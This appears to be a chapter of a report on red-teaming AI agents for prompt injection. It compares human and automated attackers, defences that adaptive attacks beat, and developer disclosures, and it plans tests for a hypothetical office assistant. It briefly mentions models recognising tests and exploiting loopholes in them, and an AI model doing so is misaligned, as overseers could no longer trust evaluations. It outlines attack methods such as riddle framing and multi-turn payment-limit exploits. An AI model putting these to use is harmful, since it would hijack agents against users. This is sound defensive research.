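Several studies have tried more than one kind of attacker on the same targets. Their best-known results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies count successes differently. In one study, people broke every scenario while an automated attacker broke 69%. In another, automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

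*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences whose developers had mostly reported attack success rates close to zero. The developers had usually replayed known attacks or run a general-purpose automated attack with limited resources. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and put substantial resources into them. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

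| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds markers, reminders or protective wording to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | More than 95% for each |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Screens text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | At least 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
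| Relies on a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 76% |

The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's. MELON's figure rose from 76% to 95% once the attacking program had information about how the defence worked. The table doesn't rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed and Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence.

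In the 2024 study, human testers used conversations to reach 52% against a defence like Circuit Breakers, while automated attacks did far worse. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning has now reached 100% against Circuit Breakers with single texts. The judges and budgets differed, but at least part of the human advantage in 2024 probably came from weak automated attacks.

Nasr and colleagues mainly used a search attack against the agent defences. It keeps a pool of attack texts and has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some of them based on earlier results. A second model scores each new result from 1 to 10, and the search uses at most 800 queries per scenario. The next table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard template on up to 80 scenarios. The medians exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded.

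| Model | Added defence | Standard template | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 81 |

The template scored zero in all three GPT-5 Mini rows, while the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. A team with only the template results could not have told these set-ups apart or known that any of them was vulnerable. The search had up to 800 tries and the template was a single text, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the gap.

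Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences that change the prompt do not make a model more robust. But in their tests on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop could be chance, because they ran the search once per scenario and found that results varied a lot between runs. PIGuard also gave some protection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without.

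### People against the search attack

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote one text at a time, which the software planted in a tool result. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise the text and try again. The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence.

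Together, the participants broke all 29 scenarios, while the search attack broke 69% of them within 800 queries. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two more scenarios than the search attack, and the other two people broke fewer than the search attack did.

Nasr and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The most important is that the 100% combines the efforts of many people, while the 69% comes from a single search run. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one will succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). Several independent runs of the search would probably also have broken more scenarios.

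Participants' skill and effort also varied. Some were experts, while others were beginners or sent the same text repeatedly, so an average across participants would understate what skilled people can do. Participants also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, whereas the search followed the same procedure each time. A person may think for several minutes before sending a text, and a program can send hundreds in that time. Comparing them over the same number of attempts therefore favours people, while comparing them over the same number of hours favours programs.

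The human and automated attacks also differed in information and aims. After each try against a classifier, the search attack received the classifier's verdict and confidence score. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The competition also paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, so some participants kept working on scenarios they had already broken.

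The competition did not control for attackers' effort, so its per-attempt success rates can be misleading. On one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it can't make the same attack more likely to work. The people who attacked the defended version must have sent better texts, or the same people had learned from earlier attempts.

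Each attack in this comparison was a single planted text rather than a conversation with the agent, so the results are not direct evidence about multi-turn probing. The tasks also had limited variety, because the competition used one pair of user task and attacker goal for each defence it tested. Many of the 29 scenarios repeat the same task with a different model.

### Why another study seems to find the opposite

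*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones. Other researchers still quote these figures, and *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) uses them to argue for more automation.

The data come from Crucible, a public practice site run by Dreadnode, the researchers' organisation. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, the user had to extract a secret from the system prompt, make the model produce an exact phrase, read a hidden database table or get an agent to run a command. Most targets were older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral.

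The site didn't record whether a user was typing or running a script, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it. They grouped each user's attempts into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than five minutes. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer requests counted as manual. For less obvious cases, they trained a classifier on features such as the timing of requests. The researchers then ran the sessions it flagged as likely automated through two language models, and counted a session as automated if either model classified it that way. In total, 868 of 19,823 sessions counted as automated.

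This method counts persistence as part of what makes a session automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so much of the difference in success could come from the number of tries. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The 69.5% and 47.6% success rates are the shares of user-challenge pairs in which the user eventually solved the challenge.

In 187 of the automated group's 347 user-challenge pairs, the user worked both by hand and with a script. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Even in purely automated sessions, a person usually wrote the script, so the study mainly compares people who used software with people who didn't.

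Users also chose their own methods. Someone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a script, which adds easy successes to the manual group. But that group also contains everyone who sent a few messages and gave up. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41% never solved anything. People who write scripts are probably more skilled and more determined, which would raise the automated rate even if the scripts themselves didn't help.

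Much of the disagreement with Nasr and colleagues comes from how each study counts successes. Mulla and colleagues score each user separately, while the 100% in the competition requires only one successful participant per scenario. Under the competition's rule, people working by hand solved 28 of the 30 Crucible challenges between them, and users with automation solved 29. Automation's 22-point advantage shrinks to one challenge, although many more people worked by hand. Scoring individuals in the competition also weakens the case that people outperform automated attacks, since the search attack beat two of the three participants who tried every scenario.

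The Crucible data contain some evidence that manual and automated attacks suit different problems. On two challenges, nobody succeeded by hand, but about half of the users who automated their attacks did. In one of these, a script failed 613 times before a misspelled table name got past the model's restrictions. In a manual session on a different challenge, a user's twelfth message extracted the secret by presenting it as the answer to a riddle. Few people would have kept going through 613 failures, but a modern attacking model could also have come up with the riddle.

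### Stronger automated attackers in 2026

The search attack in the competition used a 2025 model, and automated attackers have improved since. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its trained attacker, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from an internal copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

The 13% probably describes individual human attacks rather than the share of scenarios that participants broke together, since in the original competition they broke 35% of scenarios even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. If so, the comparison is between single texts from a mixed group of people and the attack a program chose after testing its ideas.

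As a control, Wallace and colleagues removed the human attack from each scenario and had GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, write a new one. Without access to the target, GPT-5.5's attacks did about as well as the human ones. They did much better when GPT-5.5 could test drafts on the target before submitting one, so access to the target makes a large difference even without GPT-Red's training. The comparison between GPT-Red and the human participants is also fair only if GPT-Red's attacks had to stay hidden from the user, as the participants' attacks did.

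Replaying the human attacks against GPT-5.6 gives an even less equal comparison, because by then they had become a fixed suite. All of them failed, while GPT-Red still succeeded slightly under 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't.

In September 2026, *Render Before Reading* reported a more balanced comparison, made while testing a defence that turns untrusted text into images. Seven experienced testers, hired for the study, spent 144 hours attacking agents on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Two automated attackers worked on an overlapping set of tasks. One used reinforcement learning to learn short additions to a fixed template, and the other was a language model that wrote and revised whole templates. The researchers then replayed the texts found by the testers and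 the automated attackers against every model. The results below are without the image defence, out of 42 pairs of user task and attacker goal.

| Target | Broken by people's attacks | Broken by people's or programs' attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 |

(The paper gives 45 pairs as the basis for the combined results, but its percentages for these four models correspond to whole numbers only out of 42.)

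On GPT-5.4 mini, the programs broke 15 pairs that people hadn't, but they added none on the other three models. This doesn't show that people are better at attacking robust models, because the programs never attacked GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 directly. The researchers only replayed texts that the programs had written for weaker models, while the human testers could try both targets themselves. On Claude Haiku 4.5, people left only one pair unbroken. GPT-5.4 mini was therefore the only model that both sides attacked directly and on which the programs had more than one pair left to break.

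The total for Claude Haiku 4.5 also depends on its system prompt. Under the default prompt, the model often stopped to ask about unclear payments, and no attack in the reported trials succeeded. The researchers therefore gave it a system prompt telling it to act without asking for clarification.

The expert testers in this study submitted 2,894 attack strategies for about $20,000. Each strategy cost roughly $7 and took about three minutes of work. Of these, 386 succeeded against at least one model, some of them with the image defence in place, so each successful strategy cost about $52.

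### What testers are told to look for

Instructions can change what an attacker finds even when the attacker and the target stay the same. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, from November 2026, describes an experiment that started with five sets of instructions organisations had written for human testers. A language model adapted each set to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks following each version, and the researchers sent each attack to five targets. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

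| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples, or none | 21.7%, or 14.4% |
| Explicit definitions of harm, or none | 15.1%, or 18.7% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9% or 19.2% |
| Broad, intermediate or very specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1% or 17.3% |

The kind of harm testers sought affected their success almost as much as the choice of target. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same target partly because they asked testers to look for different kinds of harm.

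The evidence is weaker for examples and definitions, which came with the original instructions, than for the kind and detail of harm, which the researchers varied systematically. There were only five original instructions, so the apparent benefit of examples could come from something else in their wording. The study also had no human testers, so the percentages don't predict how people would respond. People might ignore a long set of rules or find a definition more helpful than a model does.

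The finding still matters for comparisons between people and programs, because the two usually receive different instructions. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human participants read competition rules, while the search attack received a prompt with its own tips and rules. Some of the difference in their results could come from these instructions.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

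A fair comparison would give people and programs the same targets, harmful outcomes and judge. Both would get the same instructions, apart from technical details such as how to submit an attack. They would also know the same amount about the defences and see the same feedback after each attempt. For the office assistant, if the program can read the payment log, the human testers can too.

Both sides also have to deliver their attacks in the same way. They would write single texts for the indirect injections in scenarios 1 to 8. In scenarios 9 to 12, each side would attack once with separate messages and once with full conversations.

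The number of independent attackers is easy to overlook. If 20 people each attack a scenario, the fair counterpart is 20 separate runs of the program, each starting without knowledge of the others. Suppose *c* out of *n* attackers break the scenario. The chance that a random group of *m* of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If four of 20 testers succeed, a group of five has a 72% chance of breaking the scenario. A team can calculate the same figure for five runs of the program and so compare groups of equal size. Setting *m* to 1 compares individuals.

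Twenty runs may still be too few for a precise result. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which examined 400 automated attempts to break into a computer system, recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. Even 30 runs can reliably detect only a large difference, such as that between 50% and about 86%.

A study can't hold attempts, hours and money equal at once, and wages and computing prices change. So it should record all three and report how many scenarios each side had broken at several levels of each. The total should also include training costs, at least for a team that has to train its own attacker.

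Finally, the organisers should assign people to scenarios at random and require a minimum effort on each. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of ordinary security testing, offers a partial precedent. It placed 40 people in 20 matched pairs and allowed one member of each pair to use a language model. Those who could use one did better in 18 of the 20 pairs and found an average of 9.4 serious flaws, compared with 4.1 for the others.

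In the study, the group with language models also found 58 flaws that the other group missed, while the group without them found 16 that the first group missed, including 11 serious ones. Some of this difference is probably due to chance. If each person has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, a group of 20 will miss it 36% of the time. A comparison of attackers should therefore retest the scenarios that only one side broke, with new people and new runs. If again only that side breaks them, the other side has a real blind spot, even if its overall success rate is higher.

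## How organisations combine automated and manual testing

Organisations have to choose a mix of manual and automated testing without knowing which mix finds more successful attacks for the money, because nobody has yet run a strict enough comparison. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all use both, so the choice is often about which to do first. A team can have people find new attacks and then use software to generate variations, or it can start with an automated sweep and have people probe where the sweep nearly succeeded.

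### People first, then software

Google's testing of its office products follows the first order fairly closely. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists four sources of new attacks: human testers who imitate realistic users, automated attackers, outside researchers rewarded for reporting flaws, and attacks already made public. Google's staff reproduce each attack, check that it isn't a duplicate, label its technique and impact, and assign somebody to deal with it. A system called Simula then generates variants. Google retrains its defences on some variants and keeps others for testing. Finally, software runs the attacks against products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a new defence to measure how much the defence adds.

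The case for this order is that people can notice a harm, or a route into the product, that no catalogue lists, and software can then reproduce what they found thousands of times. But testing on variants can make a defence look better than it is. If Simula writes 50 versions of one attack, and Google trains a classifier on 40 of them and tests it on the other ten, a perfect score might show only that the classifier recognises similar versions of that attack. A stricter test would keep whole attacks, with all their variants, out of the training data, but Gavish doesn't say which kind of split Google uses. Gavish also says the new workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75%, but this measures the volume of data, not the number of weaknesses found.

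Microsoft's AI red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products. It uses a threat model to guide its tests and imitates real attacks on the complete product, which a benchmark of the model alone can't do. This work requires people to use their judgement to understand the product first, even if a toolkit such as PyRIT later sends most of the attacks.

### A sweep first, then people

The main argument for running automated tests first is cost. Google DeepMind (2025) describes searching for injection weaknesses manually as slow and inefficient, especially while models are changing quickly, and gives this as one reason for building an automated attacker. There is little point in paying a tester to find a weakness that a $15 scan can find. A scan can also record which attacks partly worked, giving the tester a starting point.

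The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) describes a related progression. Testers try individual prompts, then develop procedures for longer attack scenarios, and finally attack the whole system.

Testers who follow up on an automated sweep may miss the same things it missed. If the sweep sends only single messages, all its near misses will be single messages, and testers who spend all their time on those won't learn what happens in a conversation. A team that starts with automated testing should therefore reserve some time for manually testing what the software couldn't.

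Whether to start with manual or automated testing probably depends on what the team already has. Nobody has catalogued attacks on a new product with unusual tools, or thought through the harm it could do, so a few days of manual work beforehand will make the first automated sweep much better. A product in its tenth version may have thousands of stored attacks, and it makes sense to run those before manual testing. The order matters less after the first round, because whatever people find goes into the next sweep.

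### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released in October, divides a testing project into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when the draft was open for public comment, so some details may have changed. The right-hand column applies the phases to the office assistant.

| Phase | What the testers do | For the office assistant |
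|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agree on aims, skills and rules | Set up test accounts that hold no real money |
| Reconnaissance | Infer the design and defences from behaviour | Guess the model family from how the assistant refuses |
| Attack surface mapping | List the ways in and match them to threat libraries | Draw up the matrix of scenarios and techniques |
| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Run the sweep and the manual sessions |
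| Persistence | Check whether a compromise outlasts the session or brings new powers | See whether planted text survives in saved notes |
| Impact assessment | Measure the exposed data and the severity | Find out what a stolen login code opens |
| Reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them | Give success rates together with *k* |
| Remediation | Turn each working attack into a regression test and a detection rule | Rerun the attack after every change |

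In the exploitation phase, manual and automated testing can be done in either order. The phases before and after it depend more on people, because people have to judge what damage the company would consider serious.

Accounts like these show that combined testing is feasible on real products, with the filters, tools and deadlines that laboratory studies leave out. They don't show which mix finds the most weaknesses per hour or per dollar, because that would require a control. Google has a control for its defences, since it runs the same attacks with and without them, but Gavish describes nothing equivalent for the testing itself. Google's staff could get a partial answer with fairly little work by recording the time and money spent on each of its catalogue's four sources, and the number of weaknesses found only through that source.

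### What the developers disclose

Leading developers publish more figures on prompt injection than they used to. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". Anthropic and Google both test with adaptive attackers and report the number of attempts behind their results. Anthropic also employs expert human testers and takes part in outside contests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

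OpenAI uses GPT-Red to harden new models and measure their progress. Wallace and colleagues report that earlier versions have helped train every production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red's attacks have also worked outside simulations, where it hijacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent.

The table lists some published results. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by the technology news site VentureBeat. The Opus 5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last two rows repeat the Google and OpenAI results from earlier sections.

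| Target and test | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, safeguards off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, using tools, general adaptive attacker | 150 | 40% |
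| GPT-5.6, contest scenarios, GPT-Red | One, after testing drafts | Just under 4% |

### Why the figures can't be compared

Ranking the models by the last column would be a mistake, because the first four rows all describe the same model, and its rate runs from 0% to 78.6% depending on the task and the number of tries. Turning on the safeguards lowers the 200-try rate by just over a quarter. Figures with the safeguards off describe the model alone, so those with them on are closer to the product that customers use.

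Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model with different safeguards, and that Mythos is more permissive in biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak result in those fields therefore means little unless readers know which version was tested. The card also states that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Readers can't convert that finding into a success rate without knowing how many testers took part and how many hours they spent.

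Readers also can't adjust for different attempt budgets. VentureBeat reports that in one set of tests on Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth. The result for Opus 5 after 15 tries therefore can't be extrapolated to 150 tries to compare it with Google's.

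The success rate may not measure the same thing. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises technology news, reports that the Opus 5 test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Breaking one scenario would give a rate of 3.6% (1/28), so 2.0% can't be the share of scenarios broken. It might be the share of attacks that worked at least once in 15 repeats, or an estimate of how often 15 attacks chosen at random would break a scenario. On the first reading, about 23 attacks worked, and they could have broken between one and 23 scenarios.

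The attackers also had different powers. GPT-Red can usually change only one tool result or a few files, which makes its task harder. But it sees the user's latest message, and after a trial run it often learns how likely the target was to produce each token. An outsider attacking a finished product would seldom have that information. GPT-5.6 had also been trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of situations browser agents face, the 95% upper bound on the share vulnerable to the same kind of attack would be 2.3%. But the scenarios aren't a random sample, because developers build them by hand, and a new kind of attack could change the result.

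Outside testing may not cover prompt injection. METR, an independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's September model, but the card's summary cites METR's findings on automated AI research, not on prompt injection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for chemical and biological, cyber and manipulation risks. Neither example shows that outsiders tested whether planted text can hijack an agent.

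Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. This is reasonable evidence that Opus 5 resists those attacks better.

### Public competitions as a supply of human attacks

Few companies can employ hundreds of skilled attackers, but a contest can attract them for a few weeks. Dziemian and colleagues describe one such contest, IPI Arena, which Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants attacked agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer, and could write only in a fixed part of the outside content the agent read. They made more than 272,000 attempts, or nearly 600 each on average, and hijacked every model.

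OpenAI has since run GPT-Red on the contest's scenarios. According to TechFeed, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan and the two government institutes on the 28-scenario test it used for Opus 5. Google has cited Gray Swan's measurements for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Attacks replayed from contests become less useful over time, as any fixed suite does. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's current test replaced the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. New contests are one way to replace attacks that no longer distinguish between models.

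In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its public arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. The organisers planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November, which would give developers less chance to prepare. The arena's rules require a human participant to direct each agent, and the company watches for agents that try to escape the simulated environment.

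Models in Gray Swan's public arena have their safeguards on. The company also runs private arenas for developers, where the models sometimes have no safeguards and vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements. Public results therefore describe models with safeguards, and outsiders may never see how the same models perform without them.

The supply of skilled human attackers is also less secure than a large contest suggests. When the first arena opened in September 2024, a clever tester could usually jailbreak even the strongest models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and that fewer people are able and willing to carry them out. The new arena therefore includes beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid work. Fredrikson's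 company sells testing, so it benefits if customers think testers are scarce, but his claim is plausible. If he is right, there is a stronger case for running an automated sweep first, so that skilled testers don't spend their time on attacks that a program can find.

### Forty hours with the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant's team has run its 408-cell sweep with ten tries per cell, and now has 40 hours of testers' time. The results here are invented. Nine cells contain a confirmed success, all in scenarios 1 and 6. In another 12, the mail filter deleted every attack before it reached the assistant. Seven cells are near misses. In four, the assistant drafted a confidential mail to the outsider in scenario 3 but didn't send it. In the other three, it entered the attacker's account number in scenario 5 and then stopped to ask the employee. The remaining 380 cells contain no successes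 or near misses.

Before the testers start, the team uses software to rerun the seven near misses with the other five forms of delivery, because the sweep tried each cell with only one of the six. This takes only 350 runs (7 × 5 × 10). Three of the 35 new combinations break scenario 3, and two more are near misses in scenario 5. Scenario 3 now needs a repair, and testers don't have to spend hours showing that it can be broken.

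The team then divides the 40 hours.

| Hours | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Scenarios 5, 8 and 9, four hours each | Severity: all three can lose money |
| 8 | The five near misses in scenario 5 | The assistant almost made the payment |
| 12 | Conversations in scenarios 10, 11 and 12, four hours each | The sweep tried only a few fixed paths |
| 4 | Anything the testers think of, including ways to make the assistant unavailable | The matrix may lack a row |
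| 4 | Reruns by a second person, and notes | A success needs confirmation |

The team would skip scenarios 8 and 9 if it followed up only near misses, because the sweep found nothing in either. It gives each scenario four hours, enough for eight 30-minute sessions, because a mistake there would have serious consequences. If testers have an independent 20% chance of finding an existing weakness in each session, they have an 83% chance of finding it within eight sessions (1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>).

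The plan should be flexible. If a tester breaks scenario 9 in the first hour, most of the remaining three hours are better spent on scenario 8, where nobody has succeeded yet. A second success in scenario 9 would help the developers only if it exploited a different weakness.

### Turning one conversation into a family of regression tests

Suppose the tester's attack on scenario 9 takes six messages. The early ones get the assistant to discuss how it applies the payment limit, the middle ones establish an exception, and the last requests a payment above the limit. The payment log confirms that the attack succeeded. If the team stores only this exact conversation, the developers might block its wording without fixing the weakness, so the team turns the conversation into a set of related tests.

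1. **Shorten it.** The team removes one message at a time and runs each shorter version ten times, for 60 runs in total. Suppose this suggests that two messages are unnecessary, and the attack still works when the team removes both.
2. **Make three forms.** One replays the four remaining messages exactly. In another, a model receives an aim for each turn and words its messages to suit the assistant's replies. The third combines everything into a single message.
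3. **Change the details.** The team writes four versions of each form, with different payees, amounts, reasons and wording, which makes 12 attacks.
4. **Add harmless requests.** Four ordinary payments below the limit, with similar wording, should still go through. They show whether a repair has made the assistant refuse legitimate work.
5. **Keep some back.** The developers see three of the four versions, along with three of the harmless requests. The team uses the last version and the last harmless request only to check the repair.

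The private tests are based on the same idea as the original conversation, so they have the same limitation as Google's variants. A different tester's attack on the payment limit would be a harder test.

Each form also needs enough reruns. For example, a replay that used to succeed 40% of the time should fail six times in a row. The whole family should count as one finding, because counting 12 attacks separately would make a single weakness look like a dozen.

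In this case the best repair is probably in the payment software rather than the model. The software can reject any amount above the limit, and no conversation with the assistant can change that. Gavish describes similar fixed rules at Google, such as requiring the user to confirm an action, and notes that staff can update them faster than they can retrain a model. The regression tests then check that nobody has removed the rule by accident. NeuralTrust's account of OWASP's final phase also pairs every confirmed attack with a way to detect it. For the office assistant, this could be an alert whenever the payment software rejects an amount above the limit, since the assistant shouldn't have requested it.

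### A report that lists what nobody tested

The matrix has 2,448 combinations of scenario, technique and delivery. Conversations are impossible in the three web scenarios, which rules out 306 combinations (3 scenarios × 34 techniques × 3 channels). The team's report should account for the remaining 2,142.

| Result of the automated tests | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Attack succeeded, and a person confirmed it | 12 |
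| Attack partly worked | 9 |
| Mail filter stopped the attack | 12 |
| Assistant resisted all ten tries | 410 |
| Not tested | 1,699 |
| Not possible | 306 |
| Total | 2,448 |

Nearly four fifths of the possible combinations (1,699 of 2,142) are untested. Someone who reported only the first four rows could write that the assistant resisted 93% of the tested combinations, and many readers would think this described the whole product. Even the 410 clean combinations each have an upper bound of 26%.

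The manual sessions need a separate list, with the hours, the testers' experience and the result for each scenario. A six-message conversation may use several techniques, so it doesn't fit in a single cell of the results table as an automated test does. The testers' success rate also shouldn't be averaged with the automated sweep's. The team assigned the testers to severe scenarios and near misses, so their rate doesn't represent the assistant as a whole. The two sets of results can still be combined by counting a scenario as broken if either a person or a program has broken it.

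The report should record the model version, the safeguards, the judge and the dates so that another team can repeat the work. If the company later changes the model, the regression tests will show whether the known attacks still fail, but testers will need to rerun the combinations in which no attack succeeded.

A list of untested combinations still covers only the gaps the team knows about. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A test that finds no risk therefore doesn't show that the risk is low. If scenario 8 withstood 340 automated tries and four hours of human attack, the team can say so in its report on the office assistant, but it can't conclude that nobody will get the assistant to make that payment.
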